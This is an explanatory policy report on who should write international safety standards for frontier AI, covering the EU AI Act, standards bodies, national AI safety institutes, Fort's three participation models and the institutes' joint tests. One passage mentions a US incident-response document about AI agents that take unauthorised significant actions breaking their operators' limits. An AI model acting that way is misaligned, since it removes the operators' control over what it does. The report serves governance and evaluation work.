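# Who takes part in setting international safety standards for frontier AI: models for states, safety institutes and developers

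## What international AI safety standards are and who makes them

An AI safety standard is an agreed document on how to test, measure, report on or manage the risks of an AI system. It might specify how a laboratory checks whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or what a company has to record when a model misbehaves. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Governments and companies want standards to be international because developers sell the same model in many countries, and a test result from one country means little in another if the two countries measure different things.

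The disagreement over who should write safety standards is sharpest for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which may have dangerous capabilities. Because the models that meet this definition change, a test that is demanding for one year's best models may be trivial for the next year's. Little of the existing work on standards concerns these models. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, observed that standards organisations had so far worked mainly on shared vocabulary and on AI in general.

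### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is a recent example. Article 17 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, to run a quality management system, which means having written procedures for how they design, check, document and maintain the product. The Act leaves much of the detail open, and a European standard, EN 18286, fills it in. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle.

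The standard EN 18286 took more than three years to acquire legal force. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Following it gave companies no special legal protection until 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing the standard appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

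Under Article 40 of the AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the authorities must presume that a system built to a cited standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this moves the burden of proof to the public authority, which has to show that the company falls short. Using EN 18286 remains formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to demonstrate compliance in its own way, at its own expense and risk.

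More directly, a law or regulator can require companies to follow a named standard, or a customer can write one into a purchase contract, so that departing from it becomes a breach.

In the European case, the citation came before the duty it supports. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The first of those rules now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028.

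The same legal mechanism exists for frontier AI, but nobody has used it. Article 40 extends the presumption to general-purpose models, yet by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for them. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which helps a company show compliance but does not carry the presumption, according to European Parliament Research.

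An international standard could in principle fill the gap, since agreements between the European and international bodies allow Europe to adopt an international text whole. But an existing international standard may not meet the law's requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already existed when the European Commission asked for a new standard, EN 18286, because it judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match what the Act required. Drafters who want laws to cite an international frontier standard would therefore benefit from studying those laws before they start.

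### The bodies that write standards

A standards body is an organisation that mainly develops and publishes standards. Fort describes most of them as led by industry and deciding by consensus. They differ a good deal in who belongs and who votes.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations with one member per country, and each member has an equal vote. In ISO, that member is the national standards body, such as the British Standards Institution. The two organisations run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Fort considers it the most active and best established international group in the field, though slow.

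The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with a division that develops standards. Individual experts vote in some projects, and companies and other organisations vote in others, but countries as such have no vote. Fort doubts that the IEEE is truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants come from the United States.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose member governments hold the formal votes. Companies can join to take part in the technical work. Critics cited by Fort complain of lax procedures and politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part.

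CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members are the national bodies of the EU countries and several neighbours, including Britain, and larger countries' votes count for more. A joint committee, JTC 21, has drafted their AI standards since 2021. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national bodies, and Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards. The consumer organisation ANEC also worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

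### Safety institutes

A safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI for safety or security, whatever its official name. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute had begun that April as a government taskforce on the most advanced models. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions with such a body by October of that year. Their funding differed greatly. The British institute had about £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024/25.

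Both pioneering institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February. SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, reported that the US Department of Commerce had turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year and adjusted its priorities, making it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its NIST page of the same name described much the same tasks.

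Unlike a standards body, an institute has no members who vote, even if "standards" is part of its name. Government staff write guidance, may collect comments, and publish it. In November 2026, for instance, the American institute asked for public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the US government's abbreviation for superintelligence, and "uplift" usually means the extra ability that a system gives its user, especially to do harm. Such a document can serve as a pre-standard, meaning guidance or a test method that a standards body may later turn into a standard. CAISSI's remit on standards is to help industry develop voluntary ones. Araujo and colleagues report that some critics have nonetheless asked whether institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies.

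An institute is also not a regulator. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, so none of them could compel a company to hand over a model or keep one off the market. They test models by agreement with companies. For example, NIST reported that in May 2026 the American institute, then still called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it does much of what an institute does and also enforces the AI Act.

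Being part of a government gives an institute standing with other governments but also leaves it open to political direction. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, disclosed that officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concern about their independence. Foreign governments deciding whether to rely on the institute's test methods have reason to care about that independence.

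### What states agreed at Seoul

The main political text on linking the institutes is the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI*, which leaders adopted at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Its eleven signatories are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, contains most of the detail.

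The signatories backed one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes and undertook to encourage networks between them. In the annex, they declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They also intended to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable, so that one institute could use another's results. They listed possible steps, including exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets, sharing information about models, and monitoring incidents. The network began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

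The declaration commits its signatories to little on standards. The word appears only once across the declaration and its annex, where the signatories "intend to coordinate" their efforts to, among other aims, "promote the development and adoption of international standards". The text doesn't specify which standards, by what date, or whether the institutes should write them or contribute to the bodies that do. The UK government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, went further than the signed text by announcing that nations would "align their work on research, standards and testing". Nothing in the signed text is legally binding. Sixteen AI companies made separate safety commitments at the same summit.

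The next day, ministers from a wider group of twenty-seven countries and an EU representative signed a statement, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The additions included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but China signed neither this statement nor the leaders' text. The ministers planned to share evaluation data sets and work together on guidelines for safety testing, which is arguably more concrete than anything the leaders had agreed about standards.

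### Why the choice of members is hard

The Seoul summit did not settle who should write the standards, and the obvious candidates have different strengths. Fort judges a standard-setting process by its responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. The process has to keep up with the technology, the people and states affected have to accept the result, and those writing the standards have to know enough to produce ones that work. Each criterion favours a different set of participants.

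A small group that already agrees on most things can set standards quickly. Fort expects the Seoul signatories, mostly rich democracies allied to the United States, to settle on texts faster than a worldwide body could and to revise them more often.

The need for acceptance, however, favors broader participation. A government whose experts took no part in setting a standard has less reason to cite it in law, and Fort anticipates resistance to an allied standard, particularly from China. Even agreement between states may not be enough. A text settled behind closed doors by American and Chinese officials would have the backing of the two largest AI powers but would leave out civil society and most countries.

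The need for technical knowledge is not in itself a reason to prefer a small group or a large one. Most people who have tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities work for the developers or a few institutes. The national members of SC 42 are general standards organisations, and Fort finds that they mostly lack deep expertise in AI, so they rely on domestic interests for information. This creates a risk of capture, in which the companies that a standard is meant to constrain control how it is written. Excluding these companies would reduce that risk but also lose much of the expertise.

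Adding countries to a standards process does not always trade speed for acceptance. The European experience with EN 18286 suggests that a process can do poorly on both, and that procedure and staffing matter alongside membership. CEN and CENELEC had a single legal text to work from, public funding and a market waiting for the standard, but were still more than a year late on their original deadline. Broad membership did not settle the question of acceptance either. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission over how openly the standards bodies work.

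Membership is still the first choice to make, and Fort compares three models. The signatory model gives the work to the states that signed the Seoul Declaration, acting through their institutes. A second model adds China, either alongside all the signatories or with the United States alone. The globally inclusive model uses SC 42, which any country may join through its national body, with the institutes as advisers. Fort rates the signatory model high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and the inclusive model low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. The model with China falls between them on speed and legitimacy and matches the signatory model on expertise. These ratings are one analyst's judgements from 2024, made before the network of institutes first met.

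## Matching each kind of standard to a group of participants

Who should write a standard depends on what it covers. A shared definition of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, is more useful when widely agreed, and a year's delay does little harm. But a test of whether current models can help someone plan a biological attack may be obsolete if it arrives that late. Anyone designing a process therefore has to decide what the standard will cover before deciding who takes part.

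### Five kinds of standard

Fort borrows a classification from Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann, who sorted standards by purpose into five kinds in a 2024 article for UNESCO.

Foundational and terminology standards define terms. SC 42's main standard of this kind, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from 2022, before terms such as fine-tuning and red-teaming became common in policy. ISO/IEC (2025) put a draft amendment on generative AI to a vote between August and November.

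Process and management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, set out what an organisation must do and who is responsible for it. A frontier safety example would be an incident response plan that states who must act, and how quickly, when a released model turns out to be dangerous.

Measurement standards describe how to measure something so that another laboratory could reproduce the result, such as how much a model improves a novice's performance on weapons-related laboratory tasks. Product testing and performance standards describe the tests a product undergoes and often the result it must reach, such as the share of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards that must fail. Fort treats measurement and testing as one category because they overlap so much in frontier safety. Separating them is still useful in a negotiation because governments can agree on how to measure a danger while disagreeing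 about how much of it to tolerate.

Interface and networking standards let separate systems work together. The closest examples in frontier AI are protocols that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) use to exchange information with each other and with other software. Some already exist, such as the Model Context Protocol, but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) described them as ad hoc specifications outside any formal standards body. A protocol written for safety might require an agent to pass on a record of who authorised its actions.

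A single safety problem can call for several kinds of standard. For example, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Setting one requires a definition of the ability, a way to measure it, a level that counts as too high, and a procedure to follow when a model reaches that level. Different groups could write those parts.

### Importance and maturity

Fort also names two tests for a proposed standard. Importance is the direct positive effect the standard would probably have on frontier safety. Maturity is whether current research provides enough evidence to standardise a practice and perhaps enforce it. She adapted both from *Towards Secure AI*, a study of security standards by Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). She does not rate the five kinds of standard on either test.

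The importance of a standard has to be judged separately from which group it suits, as interface standards show. They suit a worldwide body because a protocol is more useful when more people use it. But Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, observed that there had been comparatively little demand for standards to connect advanced AI systems. Different companies' models mostly do their jobs without connecting to each other, though this may change as the use of agents grows.

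Roberts and Ziosi note that companies readily adopt connection standards because doing so opens markets to them, while standards that protect other people from a product's harms usually need a push from regulators, customers or public opinion. Including governments that can cite the result in law therefore matters a good deal for a testing standard, and less for an agent protocol.

Fort's discussion of maturity draws on NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). NIST sorted subjects into three tiers by judging qualitatively how much people need a standard, how much global involvement would improve it, how urgent it is, and how much science supports it. It warned that a standard written ahead of the science could be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

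Its top tier covers topics that are urgent and ready, including terminology, testing methods, risk management, transparency about models and data, and incident response. The middle tier, where more scientific work is needed first, includes test data sets and conformity assessment (procedures for checking that a product or company meets a standard). The lowest tier, where the foundations are missing, includes interpretability and the design of human-AI decision-making.

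These labels are coarse. NIST put testing in the top tier, but also wrote that red-teaming protocols, ways to measure whether safeguards work, and the choice of tests for safety risks might all need further study. These parts of testing matter most for frontier AI.

### Which subjects are ready in 2026

Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan with only minor editorial changes, and NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, still showed the same three tiers. The standards people are now drafting are better evidence of what is ready.

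Vocabulary is the clearest case, with the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 well advanced. Documentation is nearly as clear. In July 2026 NIST published the first of its "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes with public input and then hands to a standards body. This first draft covers what developers should publish about their models and data sets.

NIST says that its planned zero draft on testing will offer a general framework for planning tests and will not focus on specific methods. It could include instructions for a laboratory to state what it is trying to find out and what its method cannot detect, but probably not which tasks to set a model when checking for biological weapons knowledge. According to NIST's outline, the agency intends to send the text to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42.

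Incident reporting has also moved forward, with SC 42 developing a common data format for AI incident reports and NIST serving as editor. Agreeing on how to respond to each kind of incident is harder, and the 2024 plan marked it as possibly needing more work. SC 42 is also working on two red-teaming documents. These projects are limited evidence that red-teaming is mature enough to standardize, because a committee can start a project and later discover that its members disagree.

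Safety thresholds are much less ready, although they are Fort's example of what the Seoul signatories should standardise. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare frontier AI with older industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. These thresholds often leave out circumstances such as who is likely to attempt an attack.

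Developers also measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk. If every release only has to be about as safe as the one before, small increases in risk add up without any release failing the test.

Eleven friendly governments could agree on a numerical limit, but they would have trouble defending it. A safer start would be a process standard requiring each developer to state the harm it is considering, the baseline it uses, and the evidence for its threshold. Regulators could then compare developers before anyone knew the right limit.

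The choice of group therefore depends on a standard's level of detail as well as its kind. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts and concluded that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established, "trailing-edge" matters and leave detailed technical specifications to quicker organisations, such as safety institutes and industry consortia. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Their case study was fairness in language models, and they do not present it as representative of all AI standards, but their reasoning also applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, where methods change at least as fast. A rule requiring developers to test before release can stay in force for years while the tests themselves change.

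### Fort's criteria and ratings

Once the subject is important and mature enough, the choice of group depends on Fort's three criteria of responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Responsiveness includes revising a standard when the technology changes direction. Legitimacy requires a broad range of interested parties to take part without industry capturing the process, and all the relevant countries to endorse the result. The group also needs enough expertise to write requirements so specific that an assessor can judge compliance objectively.

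| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Kinds of standard it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management; measurement, testing and performance | Safety thresholds |
| United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Globally inclusive (SC 42) | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interface and networking | Shared methods for interpretability |

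Fort places process and management standards under two models, depending on their purpose. Standards that express shared values, such as the protection of civil liberties, go to the signatories, and those meant to establish a minimum of mutual trust go to the United States and China.

She also discusses how feasible each model is but does not rate them. The signatory model requires the institutes to have wider mandates and more staff, the model with China requires strong political backing, and the global model is the easiest to put into practice because SC 42 already exists.

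### A worked example with weights

Fort does not add up her ratings. The following arithmetic is an illustration, not her method. Give High 3 points, Medium 2 and Low 1, and let *r*, *l* and *e* be the weights of responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise, with *r* + *l* + *e* = 1. The scores are then:

- Seoul signatories: 3*r* + *l* + 3*e*
- United States and China: 2*r* + 2*l* + 3*e*
- Globally inclusive: *r* + 3*l* + *e*

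If all three criteria count equally, the signatories and the US-China model tie at 7 points, and the remaining model gets 5. The signatories' total minus the US-China model's is *r* − *l*, so the signatories score higher only if responsiveness counts more than legitimacy. Expertise doesn't affect this difference because both models rate High on it.

The global model scores higher than the US-China model only if *l* > *r* + 2*e*. It then also scores higher than the signatories, which requires only *l* > *r* + *e*. Because the weights sum to 1, the global model comes first exactly when *l* > (1 + *e*)/2. Legitimacy must therefore count for more than half of the total, and for more than 60% if expertise counts for 20%.

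Hypothetical weights for three subjects produce the same matches as Fort's:

| Subject | *r* | *l* | *e* | Signatories | US and China | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a dangerous capability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | **2.80** | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| Incident response plan | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.20 | **2.30** | 1.80 |
| Terminology | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 2.15 | **2.40** |

In this exercise, the choice between the signatories and the US-China model depends only on whether a late standard would do more damage than one that important countries rejected. For incident response the result is close, and moving 0.05 of weight from legitimacy to responsiveness produces a tie.

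The decimals make the ratings look more precise than they are. High, Medium and Low are ranks, so Medium need not lie halfway between Low and High. If Medium is worth 1.5 points, the US-China total under equal weights falls from 7 to 6 and no longer ties with the signatories' total. Adding up points also assumes that speed can make up for a lack of acceptance. Someone who thinks that any serious weakness would make a standard fail might instead rank the models by their worst rating. The US-China model would then come first because it is the only one without a Low.

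However, its Medium rating for legitimacy averages strong backing from two governments with the absence of nearly everyone else. A designer should consider these separately, because a test method for American and Chinese laboratories mainly needs those two governments' endorsement, while a standard meant for laws around the world needs much broader endorsement.

Feasibility could also change the order. If we read Fort's remarks on feasibility as Medium for the signatories, Low for the United States and China, and High for the global model, the equal-weight totals become 9, 8 and 8 respectively. Fort also rates each group once for all subjects, though SC 42's members may know a lot about defining terms and very little about testing AI systems for knowledge of biological weapons. Rating the groups separately for each proposed standard would be better.

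### Interpretability as a doubtful fit

Fort's example for the global model, shared methods for interpretability, does not fit well with the rest of her argument. Interpretability methods help people understand why a model produced a given output, for instance by examining the computations inside it. For the global model, she recommends vocabulary standards and interface standards, the latter so that frontier systems can work together across borders. Interpretability methods don't serve that purpose, so she may have meant interoperability. Of the five kinds of standard, interpretability methods fit best under measurement and testing, which she assigns to the signatories.

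The maturity test is a bigger problem because interpretability is in the lowest tier of the plan she cites. NIST noted that researchers had proposed many techniques for explaining AI decisions, but that there was still a significant gap in experimental evidence on how useful they are and for what purposes. It also suggested considering whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits. In March 2026 NIST still listed the subject as needing significant foundational work.

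SC 42 has nevertheless produced a document on the explainability and interpretability of AI systems, TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September. Most of the text is a taxonomy and catalogue of methods, and an annex covers their limitations. "TS" stands for Technical Specification, a label ISO uses when work is still under technical development or when agreement on a full International Standard is not yet possible.

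This gives limited support to Fort's match. A broad committee can describe and classify methods before anyone knows how well they work, and such a catalogue gives researchers in different countries shared terms. But a standard specifying which method developers should use on a frontier model, and what result to expect, would need experiments on those models by people with access to their internal workings. Neither SC 42 nor the Seoul signatories could write a sound standard of this kind until those experiments had been done.

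## Deciding what part safety institutes play

All three of Fort's models rely on the safety institutes, whether to advise on other people's drafts or to write standards themselves.

### Fort's case for the institutes

Fort gives three reasons why institutes suit this work. They combine technical knowledge with the official standing of a government body. They already cooperate across borders. They can convene companies and researchers at home, which should let them reflect the views of the national field while representing the public interest. When she wrote in 2024, institutes had done little on standards, so much of this was a forecast.

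Safety institutes have technical expertise, but they rely on others for some of it. In 2026 the American institute assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to NIST. But for a test of chemistry risks, it turned to a company, Scale AI, under a joint research agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and Scale produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best got about 67% right, and models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous.

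An institute can work this way if its staff know enough to commission a test and judge the result. A standard based on such a test would still carry over the company's choices about what to ask.

Being part of a government has helped safety institutes less than Fort expected. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the American institute to stop publishing on what leading models can do. NIST has since listed publications on two newer models from Z.ai, a Chinese company. If the reported instruction still applies to American models, other governments can read the institute's findings about Chinese models but not American ones.

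Fort's expectation about international ties has held up best. The institutes' network outlasted a change of administration in Washington, and its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026. But these ties are among friendly countries. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

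NIST can bring together a wide range of people. Its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents drew more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), though NIST's cybersecurity programme published the results, not the American institute. Representing these groups is harder than convening them. The institute's remit makes it industry's main contact in government but doesn't give it a similar role for consumer groups or civil society. In the European work on EN 18286, by contrast, a consumer organisation took part from the beginning.

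### Four roles in rising order of authority

Fort places the institutes' possible involvement on a spectrum from research and advice to acting as standards bodies themselves. Dividing that spectrum into four roles helps someone designing a process, because each role needs different permissions and people.

| Role | Mandate | Staff | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of research and test methods | To do research and publish it | Scientists and engineers who can run tests | None in the standards body; agreements with developers for access to unreleased models |
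| Adviser to the national standards body | To advise on standards | A few people who also know how standards committees work | An arrangement with the national body, which keeps the vote |
| Expert in a working group | To take part in drafting | A specialist who can stay with a project for years | Nomination by the national body |
| Setter of standards with other institutes | To agree standards on the country's behalf | Permanent staff for drafting, consultation and revision | A decision rule among the institutes, and a law, regulator or contract that gives the text effect |

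Safety institutes already supply methods. The British institute publishes Inspect and Singapore publishes Moonshot, both software for testing models. Anyone can adopt such methods without a committee's approval. Fort adds that ISO and IEC fund themselves partly by selling their standards, most of which are behind a paywall, whereas an institute's income does not depend on sales.

Advising carries slightly more authority but takes a different skill, since a good tester may know nothing about how a committee handles comments on a draft. Fort hopes that institutes could become the national bodies' main advisers on AI and so reduce the risk of capture. In 2024 she found that they had mostly not taken part in SC 42. The EU's AI Office has an extra difficulty because the EU, unlike the countries with institutes, is not a member of SC 42, so the Office would have to advise the member states' bodies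 or work through CEN and CENELEC.

An expert in a working group helps to write the text, and Fort wants that expert to set national interests aside, which is a lot to ask of a government employee. The American institute's remit includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards, so a delegate from another country could reasonably wonder whether the institute's expert was following that remit or setting it aside. NIST staff already do this kind of work, for instance as editor of SC 42's format for incident reports, though the committee decides what goes into the text.

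Fort's signatory model requires the institutes to set standards jointly, which is the role they are least prepared for. She notes that most of them, especially the British one, would need a new or wider mandate. She thinks that if their governments then made the standards binding at home, other countries might copy them, as many have copied EU rules. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed a more modest start, with members seeking consensus on a few safety practices. They suggested beginning with safety frameworks, the written policies by which companies decide how to handle dangerous capabilities.

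Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagined a much larger role for the institutes. Their cooperation would grow into an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would write safeguards and monitor whether countries complied. Countries would gain access to advanced AI chips by joining. States would have to give such an agency powers that no institute has today.

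### Mandates and resources

The American institute has the clearest formal mandate for standards. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. The remit also includes leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assessing rival countries' systems, and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The institute can fill the first three roles without any change to its remit. Its task of opposing foreign regulation would make it an awkward partner in the fourth, since other institutes might want a standard so that their governments can cite it in regulation.

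The US institute kept the same purpose when its name changed for the second time, in autumn 2026. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described an executive order by President Trump that renamed AI "super intelligence", and how NASA hurried to comply. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. For standards work, the new term is mainly a nuisance, because foreign committees will have to translate the vocabulary of an American draft before they can use it.

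The institute has several programmes that could feed into standards:

- NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests, which put a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model and score the answers by machine.
- NIST AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results.
- NIST AI 800-4, a survey of current practice and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release.
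- NIST SP 2400-801, a draft on measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027.
- An initiative on AI agents, meant to make them secure and able to work with one another.

In October 2026 it also joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's limits. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, which includes notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They are close to the incident response plans that Fort wants the United States and China to standardise, so they could serve as a draft for that negotiation.

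All of these texts are public, so they can be used as pre-standards, but the US government does not publish everything it writes about testing. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so other countries could not adopt or criticise its method.

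Britain's AI Security Institute is stronger in research than in standards. In an early account, the institute described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world and said it had run several tests of unreleased models. Araujo and colleagues counted dozens of researchers there in 2024, compared with about a dozen staff at the American institute. The British institute has also coordinated the international network since December 2025. It therefore has influence over methods, but Fort's point about its mandate still matters if anyone expects it to set standards.

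The EU AI Office has regulatory authority that the other institutes lack. It oversees the standards work that supports the AI Act, has a unit for AI safety, and began with €46.5 million in funding. It also tests models, and was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Any agreement it makes with other institutes could influence how it enforces the law, so it has more reason than they do to be careful about what it signs.

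A small institute can do a lot by specialising, as Singapore's has. The government turned an existing research centre, set up with $37 million in 2022, into a safety institute. Singapore co-leads the network's work on testing, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, and its software and guides appear throughout the network's publications. Giving every institute the same task would waste that kind of strength.

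### What the Network has done

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's own list of its ten members: the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. The membership differs slightly from the group in Fort's signatory model. Germany and Italy signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration but are not listed in their own right, and Kenya is listed but did not sign it. China has comparable bodies but is not a member.

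The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, an outside account, read it as a turn towards comparable measurement and away from a narrower focus on safety frameworks. If that reading is right, the Network has moved away from the subject that Adan and colleagues wanted it to start with. The new name fits the more modest aim of agreeing on measurement without agreeing on limits.

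#### Three joint tests

The pilot test, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta publishes the files needed to run the model, so testers needed no special permission. Korea AISI lists the benchmarks as GSM8K, SQuAD 2.0 and MMMLU, which cover school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in many languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, ran the tests on both Moonshot and Inspect and had members document their methods to see how differences in method affected the results. Korea AISI concluded that testing across languages was feasible and that members needed to align their methods.

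A second exercise in early 2025 used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports 6,000 newly translated prompts across ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. Members also gave Mistral Large more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 tasks to carry out as an agent. An AI model scored the answers in the language test, and people then checked them. Korea's institute reported that scoring was inherently subjective, that translations were imperfect and that automated scoring had limits. These findings are useful for a measurement standard because they show where two laboratories following the same instructions could still get different results.

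The third exercise, in 2025, tested models as agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. In Singapore's strand, two models acted as agents in nine languages while two others judged their behaviour, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Human annotators then reviewed the behaviour and could see the judges' verdicts. This saves time but may bias the annotators towards those verdicts, so agreement between humans and models is weaker evidence than if the annotators had not seen them.

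The exercises also show that counting members overstates how widely the Network shares control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined Kenya's part in the language test. Kenyan experts scored the Kiswahili answers and wrote that chapter of the analysis, while Singapore built the scoring tools and led the overall analysis. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and nothing in the published records gives it the right to repeat the test. A standard based on such a test would therefore gain less legitimacy from Kenya's membership than the membership list suggests.

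The United States was absent from much of this work. Korea's institute names it among the countries leading the testing work in November 2024, but neither the report on agents nor the full report on languages, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), lists it as a participant. The other nine members all took part in both.

#### The first best-practice document

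American influence is much easier to see in the Network's written guidance. In February 2026, after the San Diego meeting, members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Among other things, they agreed that evaluators should state their objective in advance, make their work repeatable and report uncertainty. They left five questions open, including how much evaluators should publish when their methods could help someone misuse a model. NIST said the consensus reflected many of its own institute's efforts, including its draft on benchmark tests.

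In July the Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds mainly on that American draft, NIST AI 800-2. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators (organisations other than the developer that test a model) using existing tests. It covers how to choose a test that measures the ability in question, run it and find errors.

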